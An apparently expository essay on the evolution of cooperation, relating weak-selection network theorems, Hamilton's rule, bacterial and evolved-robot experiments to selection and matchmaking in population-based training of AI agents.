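1. **Two different agents.** Every pair has the same expected time τ. One step back, one of the two lines of descent moves to a random other agent. With probability 1/(N − 1) it meets the other line, and otherwise we again have two different agents. So τ = 1 + τ(N − 2)/(N − 1), which gives τ = N − 1.
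2. **An agent and its rivals.** Two steps on the replacement graph lead back to the start with probability 1/(N − 1). So τ(2,0) = (N − 1)·[1 − 1/(N − 1)] = N − 2.
3. **An agent and its partners.** A partner is always a different agent, so τ(0,1) = N − 1.
4. **An agent and its rivals' partners.** After two replacement steps, the walk is at any particular other agent with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1)². The interaction step may lead back to some agents more often than to others. But each agent's probabilities of choosing its partners add up to one, so averaged over all starting points, the walk ends where it began with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1)². So τ(2,1) = N − 1 − (N − 2)/(N − 1).

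The difference τ(2,1) − τ(0,1) is therefore −(N − 2)/(N − 1). Substituting these values gives

−c(N − 2) − b(N − 2)/(N − 1) > 0

and dividing by N − 2 gives

−c − b/(N − 1) > 0

No positive b and c satisfy this condition, which does not depend on the interaction graph. The result is the same whether agents play on a ring, on a grid or in fixed pairs that never meet anyone else. Strong pairwise ties were the best structure for cooperation when copying was local, with a threshold close to 1, but they make no difference once copies can go anywhere.

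We can check the result in two ways. When everyone can replace everyone, l/(hg) in Allen and Nowak's exact condition becomes 1/(N − 1), and the condition simplifies to the same inequality. We can also count payoffs directly. If six cooperators stand at random places on the ring of 12, each neighbour of a cooperator cooperates with probability 5/11, and each neighbour of a defector with probability 6/11. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.36 per game on average and defectors earn 1.64. The gap is 1.27, which equals c + b/(N − 1).

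The second check also shows why the interaction graph doesn't matter. Without selection, whole-population copying shuffles the agents, so every arrangement of a given number of cooperators is equally likely. A cooperator's partners are then no more likely to cooperate than anyone else's. The term b/(N − 1) appears only because a cooperator can't be its own partner.

Cooperators have the same disadvantage, c + b/(N − 1), under birth-death updating, where copies stay next to their parents. So if agents already compete globally and no other step depends on payoffs, placing copies anywhere does not increase that disadvantage under weak selection.

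Global placement harms cooperation even when agents compete locally. Suppose agents on a ring compete only with their two neighbours to reproduce, and the winner's copy overwrites a random agent anywhere. Copying still shuffles the population, so a cooperator and a neighbouring defector receive the same amount on average from their other partners. But the cooperator loses c in every game, and the defector receives b from this cooperator in half of its games. The cooperator's average payoff per game is therefore lower than the defector's by c + b/2, which is 2.5 in the example and about twice the gap under global comparison. If rivals never played each other, the cooperator would still be behind by c. As long as agents compete on their own payoffs, changing the comparison pool can't help cooperators when copies land at random.

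### Wider copying under strong selection

These results apply to weak selection. Several simulations with stronger selection gave different results, and some suggest that copying from further away helps cooperation.

Zhi-Xi Wu and Ying-Hai Wang, in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, put 40,000 agents on a 200 by 200 grid. Each agent always played the four agents directly beside it, but the number it could learn from was set to 4, 12, 24, 40 or the whole population. A learner compared its payoff with that of one agent chosen at random from those it could learn from, and copied that agent with a probability that rose steeply with the difference. If the other agent's payoff was higher by at least the value of one round of mutual cooperation, the learner copied it more than 99.9% of the time.

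Cooperation did best with 12 possible models. At low costs, cooperators could then eliminate defectors altogether. With wider learning neighbourhoods, the results depended on timing:

- **One agent at a time:** With 24 or 40 possible models, learning from further away helped only in a narrow range of costs, and this range shrank as the neighbourhood grew. When agents could learn from the whole population, cooperators died out at any positive cost.
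- **All agents at once:** Every widening of the learning neighbourhood improved on learning from partners alone. Cooperators survived in considerable numbers even with whole-population learning, provided that the cost was very small.

This seems to contradict the rule that any mismatch between the two graphs hurts cooperation. Wu and Wang attribute the difference to their copying rule and to stronger selection. The peak at 12 may occur because 8 of the 12 models are not the learner's partners, so cooperators less often compete with agents they have just helped. Strong selection must also play a part, because Allen and Nowak prove that under weak selection this kind of pairwise comparison never favours cooperation, even with separate neighbourhoods.

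Why simultaneous updating sometimes rescued cooperation under whole-population learning is less clear. Wu and Wang left the mechanism for future work, and their approximate equations, which assume one-at-a-time updating, predict extinction. The ring of 12 suggests a possible explanation. Strong selection rarely overwrites high scorers, so cooperators inside a block can stay where they are while their copies scatter and fail elsewhere. Weak selection overwrites good and bad agents almost equally often, so it doesn't protect a block this way.

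These cooperators needed the benefit to be many times the cost. In a related set of runs, Wu and Wang gave some agents many more models to learn from than others. Cooperators dominated when the benefit was about 84 times the cost, but defectors dominated when it was about 37 times.

The advantage of wider learning also depends on the kind of strategy. In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli had earlier separated the two neighbourhoods in a model where agents choose how much to invest in helping others instead of either cooperating or defecting. Wu and Wang report that cooperation on a grid could not last in that model once the two neighbourhoods differed in size by more than 0.5 on the scale used there.

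### Public goods and punishment

Two studies of public goods games found a partial or complete exception to the rule. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, Masaaki Inaba and Eizo Akiyama simulated 1,000 agents, half of them initially cooperators, with about four partners each. As they widened the replacement graph to reach agents up to 20 links away, cooperation in public goods games eventually stopped falling or recovered. But in some of their main examples, it was still lower with a very wide replacement graph than with a local one. The result is better evidence against medium-range copying than for global copying.

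Inaba and Akiyama offer a tentative explanation based on a toy network of two linked stars, one of cooperators and one of defectors. When agents copied only direct neighbours, those at the tips of the defecting star could learn only from their own hub. When agents instead copied others two links away, the tips could learn from the cooperating hub, and the average chance that an agent cooperated rose from 56% to between 62% and 67%. They caution that this may not be what happens in the large networks. Their donation games mostly showed the expected decline, but the benefit in those games was at most 1.9 times the cost, well below the threshold of about 4 for local copying. Under the weak-selection theory, there was therefore little cooperation to lose.

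Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects*, went further and found that global copying made cooperation more robust. They placed 100 agents on a ring, where each played a public goods game with its four nearest neighbours. Agents could also be punishers, who paid to fine any defectors they saw. All agents updated at once, each copying a randomly chosen agent if that agent had earned more. Among the combinations tested, cooperation was most robust when agents played and punished locally but copied from the whole population.

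Their explanation is that a defector does better than the neighbours it exploits, so local copying spreads its strategy. Across the whole ring, however, agents surrounded by cooperators do better than agents near a defector, so global copying spreads their strategy. The opposite happened on the ring of 12, where the highest scorer after the first round of copying was a defector.

Punishment probably accounts for the difference. In this game, contributing costs 1 and returns 0.4 to the contributor, so defecting saves 0.6. The fine is 6 times the share of punishers among the agents watching, so a defector with one punisher among its four neighbours loses 1.5. That defector would earn more by cooperating, so agents with enough punishers around them no longer face a social dilemma. Population-wide copying favours whichever strategy currently earns more, so it then spreads cooperation instead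 of defection. This fits the results of Okada and colleagues, who found that more global copying meant less cooperation when at least a quarter of an agent's game partners came from the whole population.

### Separating partners from rivals completely

On Hauert and Szabó's grid, agents play those beside them and compete with those on the diagonals, so the two graphs don't overlap. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, agents play only those on the other colour and compete only with those on their own. With no overlap, cooperation should have no chance under weak selection. In these simulations, which used stronger selection, it survived when the benefit was about 25 times the cost, though higher ratios gave stranger results.

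| Benefit divided by cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 25 | Cooperators die out on both colours |
| About 25 to 135 | Cooperators are equally common on both colours |
| About 135 to 556 | Cooperators are common on one colour and rare on the other |
| Above about 556 | Usually one colour all cooperates and the other all defects |

The two colours start out equivalent, and one becomes more cooperative by chance. Agents on the less cooperative colour earn more on average, so half of the population partly exploits the other half. This arrangement can last because the exploited agents never have to compete with the agents exploiting them.

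At ratios of several hundred, bursts of defection interrupt this state. Small patches where both colours defect appear by chance. If a patch grows beyond a critical size, it spreads through the surrounding area and cooperation crashes. The spread stops when the patch reaches a small group where both colours cooperate, since such groups can invade areas of defection. Areas where only one colour cooperates can in turn invade these cooperative areas, which restores the original imbalance. As the cost falls, the bursts become rarer and larger, until one wipes out a strategy on one colour.

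After that, the agents on the uniform colour can only copy the strategy they already have. On the other colour, defectors still earn slightly more than cooperators, but the difference hardly affects copying when the cost is so small. If the benefit is 1,000 times the cost, an agent choosing between a cooperator and a defector with otherwise equal payoffs picks the defector about 50.2% of the time. The strategy that is already more common on that colour therefore usually takes over. Cooperation on both colours is the least likely of the four possible final states, even at this low cost.

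This model shows that cooperators can survive strong selection without ever competing against their partners. But copying in the model is local, not global, because each copy lands diagonally next to its parent. Cooperators can therefore form clusters within each colour, and the two colours can support each other where their clusters overlap.

### What "global comparison favours defection" means

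The phrase is convenient, but the theorems establish something narrower. In the donation game under weak selection, cooperators have a disadvantage of c + b/(N − 1) under either of these rules:

- The whole population competes by payoff to reproduce, and the winner's copy replaces a random neighbour of its parent.
- A random agent dies, and the whole population competes by payoff to replace it.

Allen and Nowak prove the result under the first rule for every pair of graphs their theorem covers, and the derivation above proves it under the second rule for any interaction graph. Neither proof covers global comparison followed by a second, local round of selection. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli found that cooperation could survive there, as long as copies stayed next to their parents.

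"Favours" refers only to fixation probabilities, which can differ very little. For 100 agents with b = 3 and c = 1, where each unit of payoff raises an agent's reproductive rate by 0.1%, the formula in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a lone cooperator a 0.95% chance of taking over under whole-population copying. The chance is 1% for a neutral mutant and 1.05% for a lone defector. If mutations are rare, the population would therefore spend only slightly more time defecting than cooperating.

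Truncation selection in AI training is far stronger than this, and no theorem here covers it. Strong selection could make cooperation decline much faster, and in Wu and Wang's simulations where agents updated one at a time, cooperators disappeared completely under whole-population learning. But strong selection could also protect successful blocks, and in their simulations with simultaneous updating, cooperators sometimes survived.

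The result also applies only to games in which defecting always gives the higher payoff. In other two-strategy games, whole-population copying makes the population behave as if it were well-mixed, at least under weak selection, so some cooperation may remain. In the version of the snowdrift game that Ohtsuki and colleagues analyse, two cooperators share the cost of shovelling. With b = 3 and c = 1, a large well-mixed population settles at 80% cooperators, so whole-population copying would leave most agents cooperating.

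The proofs also assume that agents have fixed strategies, that each agent's own payoff determines its success, and that a copy takes over the partners of the agent it replaces. The last assumption suits animals or people with a fixed place in a network, but a training system can give a copy any partners. If it matches copies of the same agent with each other, a cooperator's copies can benefit from one another even when they are scattered across the population.

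## When copies of the same agent meet each other

Biologists who study altruism between relatives often find that global competition helps cooperation. In their models, cooperators do best when they interact with relatives but compete with the whole population. Experiments with bacteria and simulated robots have confirmed this. These results are consistent with the network theorems when we consider both which agents a new copy plays and which agent it replaces.

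### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964) proposed that selection can favour an act that reduces the actor's own reproduction if it helps relatives enough, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. The condition is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of a half and cousins an eighth, but the modern definition doesn't mention families. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, use a regression slope:

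r = Cov(p, p′)/Var(p)

In the donation game, p is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and p′ is its partner's value. With only two types, the slope is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. If a share x of the population cooperates, these chances are r + x(1 − r) and x(1 − r). A cooperator therefore earns b[r + x(1 − r)] − c per game on average and a defector earns bx(1 − r), a difference of rb − c.

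We can apply this to the ring of 12 agents, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before.

| Agents that cooperate | Cooperators' partners that cooperate | Defectors' partners that cooperate | r | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 16 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 1 to 4, 7 and 9 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 6 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each agent plays two games, so the gaps in average payoff are twice the values in the last column. When the two new copies ended up among defectors, relatedness fell from 0.63 to zero, and the cooperators' advantage disappeared too.

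*The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the general form of the rule covers any cause of this association, not just kinship. Two neural networks with copied weights can therefore count as related under the rule.

The simple rule assumes that costs and benefits are additive. Okasha and Martens also analyse a game in which two cooperators each get a bonus D. Selection then favours cooperation if rb − c + D[r + x(1 − r)] > 0, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. With b = 3, c = 1, D = 2 and unrelated partners (r = 0), cooperation spreads once more than half the population cooperates. Biologists can keep the rule by redefining b and c as regression slopes, but Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that this yields no new predictions, because one has to know how the trait's frequency changed before fitting the regression. Van Veelen (2025),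 in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, instead adds terms for nonlinear effects. The simple rule is enough for the donation game, which has no such effects.

### When relatives are also rivals

Keeping offspring close to home raises relatedness, but Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that this can completely fail to promote altruism, because relatives who stay together also compete with each other.

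His model has infinitely many patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the simplest version, they reproduce asexually. An altruistic female gives up c offspring, and all the females on her patch, including her, share b extra offspring equally. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability s and otherwise moves far away. The residents and newcomers on each patch then compete for its N places.

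Let R be a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. The act adds b offspring with relatedness R and removes c offspring with relatedness 1. Of the b − c additional offspring, a share s stay on the patch and displace as many others. A share s of those displaced were also born there, so they have relatedness R too. The overall effect is

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R

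Relatedness itself depends on s. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they don't, both of their mothers were born there with probability s², in which case the relatedness is again R. So

R = 1/N + s²R(N − 1)/N

Substituting this into the overall effect shows that the act is favoured only if b/N > c. The left side is the altruist's own share of the benefit, so the altruist itself must gain more from the act than it loses. The condition doesn't depend on how many daughters stay. The table shows the calculation for four females per patch, with b = 3 and c = 1.

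| Daughters that stay | Relatedness R | Gain through relatives, bR | Loss through displaced relatives | Net effect after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.03 | −0.12 |

In the last row, the net effect would be +0.91 if the extra offspring displaced only strangers.

Hamilton had noticed that local competition slows the spread of altruism, and credited the point to a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane, as Taylor (1992) recounts in a companion paper. But the exact balance between the two effects was a surprise. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, later argued that the balance isn't quite exact even in this kind of model, but it is close enough to explain why keeping relatives together doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

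This is the same cancellation that defeats cooperators under birth-death updating on networks. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) measures relatedness against an agent's local competitors instead of the whole population, which lets us put both cases in Hamilton's terms. Using Allen and Nowak's conditions for 100 agents with four neighbours each, we get a relatedness of 23/98, or 0.23, under death-birth updating. Hamilton's rule then requires b/c to exceed 4.26, the threshold given earlier. Under birth-death updating, relatedness is −1/99, so no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule. Birth-death updating draws parents from the whole population, but agents still compete locally for places.

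Taylor also found that altruism can evolve in his model if offspring help each other just before they disperse, which is the best time to help relatives. If each female has k offspring, the condition is still b/N > c, but kN individuals now share the benefit. With four females and ten offspring each, selection favours an act that costs 1 if its total benefit exceeds 4, although the altruist gets back only a fortieth of that benefit.

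### Bacteria under local and global competition

In Taylor's model, daughters that stay at home increase both relatedness and local competition. The theorist Steven Frank separated the two by making the share of competition that is local a quantity of its own, a. If a replaces s² in Taylor's expression, the condition for altruism becomes

−c + bR − a(b − c)R > 0

With entirely global competition, a is 0 and the condition becomes Hamilton's rule, bR > c. With entirely local competition, a is 1 and the left side reduces to −c(1 − R), which is never positive.

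In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling varied relatedness and the scale of competition separately in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with cystic fibrosis. The bacterium releases molecules called siderophores, which collect iron that nearby cells can also use. Making siderophores takes energy, and a mutant that makes none grows well by using its neighbours' siderophores. The experiment used producers as cooperators and these mutants as cheats.

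Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats. In the high-relatedness treatments, a single clone founded each tube, so each cell's neighbours were its own close kin. In the low-relatedness treatments, two clones founded each tube. The researchers let the bacteria grow for a day and then chose founders for the next set of tubes in one of two ways:

- **Global competition:** They mixed the contents of all 12 tubes and picked founders at random from the mixture. A tube that had grown more therefore supplied more of them.
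- **Local competition:** They took equal numbers of founders from every tube, however well it had grown.

They ran four populations under each of the four combinations for six rounds, or about 42 bacterial generations. Cooperators did better with high relatedness and with global competition, and relatedness mattered less when competition was local. Together these factors explained 94% of the variation in how common cooperators were at the end. Cooperators became significantly more common only when single clones founded the tubes and competition was global. When competition was local, every tube supplied the same number of founders, so a tube started by a single cooperator clone gained nothing from growing better.

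The global treatment resembles whole-population copying in AI training. The researchers pooled the whole population and placed founders in new tubes regardless of where they came from. The most productive groups left the most descendants. This mixing didn't hurt cooperators, because each founder then divided and filled its new tube with its own descendants. On the ring of 12, by contrast, a cooperator's copy arrived alone among defectors.

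The result can also be interpreted as group selection. Science News' *One-Celled Socialites* reported that supporters of group selection had argued that cooperation would evolve when groups compete with each other but not when competition is mainly within them. This describes the same experiment in terms of tubes instead of cells, and the practical advice is the same. Later work with this bacterium also supported Taylor. Limited dispersal alone did not favour cooperation, but dispersal in groups could favour it by keeping relatives together while exposing them to wider competition.

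### Robots that share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) came closer to AI training by evolving small neural networks that controlled simulated robots. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. The robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. After each delivery, an output of the robot's network determined whether the robot kept the reward, c, or gave it up so the other seven could share a larger reward, b. Thirty-three genes, initially random, set the network's connection strengths.

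The researchers controlled relatedness (r) by cloning. Eight copies of one robot gave r = 1, and eight robots grouped at random gave r = 0. For intermediate values, they mixed clones and calculated r as the average chance that a robot and a random groupmate were identical. Seven copies of one robot and one of another gave about 0.75, proportions of 6:1:1 gave about 0.54, and 3:3:2 gave about 0.25.

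Robots could only help members of their own group, but they competed for reproduction across the whole population of 1,600 robots. Each robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its own score, which included what others had shared with it. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

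Altruism evolved whenever r was greater than c/b. When r was smaller, the robots ended up sharing very little. When the two were equal, the average share of food items given away did not differ significantly from its starting value of one half, and populations drifted in different directions. At the lowest c/b, 0.01, where the benefit was 100 times the cost, sharing became very common at every positive level of relatedness but stayed close to zero among unrelated robots, as the theory of whole-population copying would suggest.

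This is good evidence that Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on weak selection. In tests on two sets of evolved robots, at least 40% of moderate mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter. The researchers did design the rewards to simply add up, though. The robots also couldn't remember past encounters, so they couldn't reward or punish particular partners.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* used pairs instead of groups. It evolved populations of 100 robots for 500 generations, pairing each robot with either its own clone or a random member of the population. Helping rose to high levels among clones. In all ten simulations with random partners, helping stayed very low, and robots helped each other less often than they would have by chance.

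### Selecting individuals or whole teams

If mixed teams undermine cooperation, a designer could make the members of each team identical or score each team as a unit. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tried both in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*. They evolved 100 teams of ten simulated robots for 300 generations, with 20 runs per setting. Teams consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and they selected either individuals or teams from the whole population.

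In the task most relevant to cooperation, the arena held six small tokens and four large ones. One robot could move a small token and earn a point for itself. Moving a large token took at least two robots, but gave a point to all ten team members, whether or not they helped. A large token was worth ten times as much to the team as a small one, but the robots that moved it gained no advantage over their teammates.

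| Team members | Unit selected | What the best teams mostly collected |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individuals | Large tokens |
| Clones | Teams | Large tokens |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Small tokens |
| Unrelated | Teams | Large tokens |

In another run, the researchers selected individuals from mixed teams but initially gave the whole reward for a large token to the two robots that moved it. Over 300 generations, the robots evolved to prefer large tokens. When the researchers began sharing the reward among the whole team, cooperation collapsed within 200 generations and the teams' scores fell.

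Among clones, selecting individuals worked as well as selecting teams. The researchers chose parents in proportion to their scores, so a genome's total chance of selection was the same whether its ten copies were counted separately or together. They thought stricter selection might break this equivalence by rewarding genomes with one very high-scoring copy. But when they selected only the best 30% of the population, they found no significant difference between individual and team selection in any of their three tasks. Population-based training often uses truncation selection of this kind.

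Selecting whole teams protected cooperation in mixed teams, but it was inefficient. Suppose each cooperator in a team of ten gives up 1 point to give its teammates 3 in total, and every member's score is the team's average. Cooperating adds 2 points to the team's total and so raises the cooperator's score by 0.2, whether or not its teammates are related to it. But if each of the other nine members cooperates with probability one half, their choices make the average vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Selection therefore often discards good agents and copies poor ones because of their teammates. In the robot task that needed no cooperation, mixed teams selected as units performed worst.

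Clones also have a drawback, because a population of 100 cloned teams tests only 100 different genomes at a time, compared with 1,000 in mixed teams. When the task needed no cooperation, individually selected mixed teams did best. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers equalised the number of genomes and the number of trials per genome.

Team selection also assumes that more cooperative teams score higher. Ispolatov and colleagues note that models of selection between groups usually make this assumption. In their own model, which does not, cooperation needed local selection between groups. A designer can also change the rewards instead of the selection. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) adds other agents' rewards, weighted by genetic similarity, to each agent's own and derives a condition equivalent to Hamilton's rule.

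### Whom a copy plays and whom it displaces

Comparing agents across the whole population does not by itself harm cooperation. It helped in the bacterial and robot experiments because cooperators could benefit their relatives without competing mainly against them. Cooperation suffers when copying leaves cooperators no more likely than defectors to meet other cooperators. Placing copies locally prevents this, but it can also make relatives displace each other.

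| Arrangement | Whom a copy displaces | Whom a copy plays | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death updating on a network | A neighbour, often a relative | Neighbours, often relatives | Never, under weak selection |
| Whole-population copying onto a fixed network | Anyone | Mostly unrelated agents | Never, under weak selection |
| Whole-population selection with cloned groups | Anyone | Its own clones | When b > c |

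The term "well-mixed" can hide the difference between comparing scores across the whole population and spreading copies across it. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, explain perfect mixing as placing offspring at an arbitrary location, not necessarily among their own kind. This placement affects whom the copies meet, and it doesn't follow from comparing everyone's scores.

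Two versions of a simple training scheme show how much this can matter. There are 100 agents, 20 of which cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each agent plays one game per round. The algorithm then ranks all 100 and overwrites the bottom 20 with copies of the top 20.

If every agent plays a copy of itself, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn nothing. The top 20 agents are all cooperators and the bottom 20 are all defectors, so the number of cooperators rises to 40, then 60, 80 and 100, and no defectors remain after four rounds.

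When partners are random, about 16 of the 20 cooperators meet defectors and earn −1, while the other four meet each other and earn 2. The 16 defectors that meet cooperators earn 3, and the remaining defectors earn nothing. The top 20 are those 16 defectors and the four cooperators that met each other. The bottom 20 are the other 16 cooperators and four defectors. Overwriting the bottom 20 with copies of the top 20 leaves about eight cooperators, and another round leaves about one.

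The two versions have the same comparison pool, strength of selection and game. They differ only in matchmaking, which changes relatedness from 1 to about −0.01.

Selection can favour cooperation even when copies play each other in only some of their games. If an agent plays its own copies in a share m of its games and random partners in the rest, relatedness is very nearly m, so cooperation is favoured when m is greater than c/b. Here that means just over a third of the games. With 20 cooperators and m = 0.5, cooperators average about 0.8 per game and defectors about 0.3. If m is only 0.2, cooperators average about 0.1 and defectors about 0.5, so ranking the whole population favours defection again.

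## What population-based training compares, copies and replaces

Ranking 100 fixed strategies and overwriting the bottom 20 models the copying step of population-based training (PBT) but omits most of the rest. In a real run, agents learn between rounds of copying, their scores may measure a team's success instead of their own, and they usually have no fixed neighbours. Whether the results about cooperation apply to real runs depends on these differences.

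### The algorithm

In the algorithm that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues published in 2017, an agent consists of the weights of its neural network, which determine how it behaves, and a few settings (hyperparameters), such as the learning rate, which determine how it learns. All agents run this loop in parallel:

```
repeat until training ends:
    train for one step, using the agent's own settings
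    update the agent's score
    if the agent has trained long enough since its last change:
        look for a better agent to copy               ("exploit")
        if there is one:
            take over its weights and settings
            randomly alter the settings               ("explore")
            score the new agent
```

Agents learn during the training step, by ordinary gradient descent, but the score used to compare them can measure something other than what gradient descent optimizes. In one experiment, networks learned to translate English into German, and the algorithm compared them by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't improve directly. An agent can therefore learn from one reward while selection acts on another. This matters when agents play in teams.

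The waiting period gives learning time to have an effect. It lasted between 1 and 10 million steps for agents playing video games, and 2,000 steps for the translation networks. For the copying step itself, the experiments used three different rules:

| Rule | Agents compared | When an agent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Everyone, by rank | It is in the bottom 20%, and copies a random member of the top 20% |
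| Binary tournament | The agent and one random other | The other has a higher score |
| T-test | The agent and one random other | The other's average over ten episodes is higher, by a statistically significant margin |

Tournaments and t-tests compare only two agents at a time, but the second can be any other agent in the population. Under all three rules, the copy goes where the weaker agent was.

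After copying, the algorithm multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value from that setting's original range. It doesn't change the copied weights. The game-playing populations had between 10 and 80 agents. Populations of ten or fewer tended to do worse because they could lose their variety and get stuck on a poor solution. Populations of 20 to 40 were large enough for consistent gains.

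Truncation did slightly better than tournaments at training image generators, and researchers still use it. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bottom 25% with copies of the top 25%.

### How strong the selection is

Truncation and tournaments use only the ranking of scores, not the size of the differences. Suppose one agent in 100 has a strategy that always scores best. Under either rule, the number of agents with that strategy roughly doubles each round while it is rare. If all agents update together, the strategy takes over the population in about nine rounds of truncation or ten rounds of tournaments. Under weak selection, by contrast, a lone mutant with a small advantage usually disappears.

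Noise in the scores can make selection much weaker than this. Suppose defectors earn 1 more than cooperators on average, but single-game scores have a standard deviation of 10. If a tournament compares a cooperator and a defector on one game each, the cooperator scores higher 47% of the time, which is close to the conditions that the weak-selection theorems assume. If it compares their averages over 100 games, the cooperator scores higher 24% of the time, and over 1,600 games, 0.2% of the time. Evaluating agents over more games, which developers would normally regard as an improvement, therefore strengthens selection against cooperators.

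The t-test partly guards against copying defectors. With ten episodes per agent and the usual 5% significance level, copying happens only if the two averages differ by almost a full standard deviation of the episode scores. A small advantage for defectors would rarely produce such a gap.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues adapted the algorithm in 2018 to agents that play each other. In their version of Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete for five minutes to take each other's flags. For each match, the system picks one of the 30 agents at random, adds three others of similar skill, and splits the four into teams at random. An agent that would lose to the first pick 90% of the time is about 18 times less likely to be added than an evenly matched one.

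An agent's fitness is its Elo rating, a measure from chess used to predict who will win. The researchers treated a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, and estimated the ratings from training matches. The system periodically compares each agent with another chosen at random by predicting the result if two copies of one played two copies of the other. These matches are hypothetical, since no agent plays alongside itself in training.

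An agent copies its rival if the rival is predicted to be likely enough to beat it. The paper gives the condition as a win probability of "less than 70%", which, taken literally, would make an agent copy rivals that it usually beats. Presumably the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points.

The loser copies the winner's network, settings and internal rewards. The internal rewards are the points an agent receives during learning for each of 13 events, such as capturing a flag or seeing a teammate capture one. Most inherited values then have a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction. The agent has to play 1,000 games before it can change again, so it can change at most 450 times in a full run of about 450,000 games.

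### Simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator. The system drew four agents at random for every match, regardless of skill, and again used Elo ratings as fitness.

An agent could first copy another after processing 2 billion frames, and then once every 400 million frames. The system compared it with one random agent that had also finished its waiting period. If the first agent's expected win rate against the other was below 47%, it copied the other agent's whole network. That threshold corresponds to a gap of only 21 rating points, but one match moved a rating by less than a tenth of a point, so a gap that size took at least a couple of hundred matches to develop. For each setting, the first agent was equally likely to take the other's value or keep its own, and the resulting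 value then had a 10% chance of being altered.

The agents did learn to cooperate within teams. The researchers tested one agent at two stages of training by giving it the ball with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side. Over 100 trials with the teammate on the left, successful passes rose from 0 after 5 billion steps to 76 after 80 billion, while interceptions fell from 100 to 24. With the teammate on the right, passes rose from 31 to 56. Early in training, agents mostly chased the ball because one of their rewards was for moving towards it. Selection quickly reduced the weight of that reward relative to the others.

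So whole-population copying was compatible with cooperation here, but the agents didn't face a social dilemma. Passing doesn't lower the passer's fitness, because both teammates' ratings depend on whether the team wins. If passing wins matches, selection favours agents that pass. This resembles selecting whole teams of robots, which also protected cooperation among unrelated agents. Averaging over many matches reduces the effect of bad teammates on a good agent's rating. Opposing teams have no reason to cooperate, since one can only win if the other loses. We need experiments that contain a social dilemma, such as those of Wang and colleagues in the next section, to learn how PBT affects cooperation in one.

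### Matching the algorithm to the theory

The table puts these systems in the terms of the evolutionary models.

| Part of the theory | Original algorithm | Capture the Flag | Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction graph | None, because agents train alone | Four agents of similar skill, redrawn every match | Four random agents, redrawn every match |
| Fitness | The agent's own score | Rating based on team wins | Rating based on team wins |
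| Comparison pool | Whole population | Whole population, two agents at a time | Whole population, two agents at a time |
| Placement | The weaker agent's place, anywhere | The weaker agent's place, anywhere | The weaker agent's place, anywhere |
| Strength of selection | Strong, except for small differences under the t-test | Strong above a 70% predicted win rate | Strong above a 53% predicted win rate |
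| Timing | Each agent in its own time | Each agent in its own time | Each agent in its own time |
| Mutation | Settings only | Settings and internal rewards | Settings, including reward weights |

The soccer system closely matches the model of whole-population copying in its comparison pool and placement, but not in its interaction graph. An agent's "place" is only an entry in a list, and the agent has no lasting partners. Wherever the system puts an agent's copies, they are no more likely to play each other than any other two agents are. If these agents played a donation game for individual scores, selection would favour defection because the matchmaking is random, and restricting copying to nearby entries in the list would not change that.

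Matching by skill can bring similar agents together. For example, a two-player donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 could use the Capture the Flag matchmaking formula. If half the agents cooperate and a defector's estimated chance of beating a cooperator, based on their ratings, is 70%, each agent is about twice as likely to meet its own type as the other. This gives a relatedness of about 0.35, just over the one third needed under Hamilton's rule, so cooperators earn slightly more than defectors on average.

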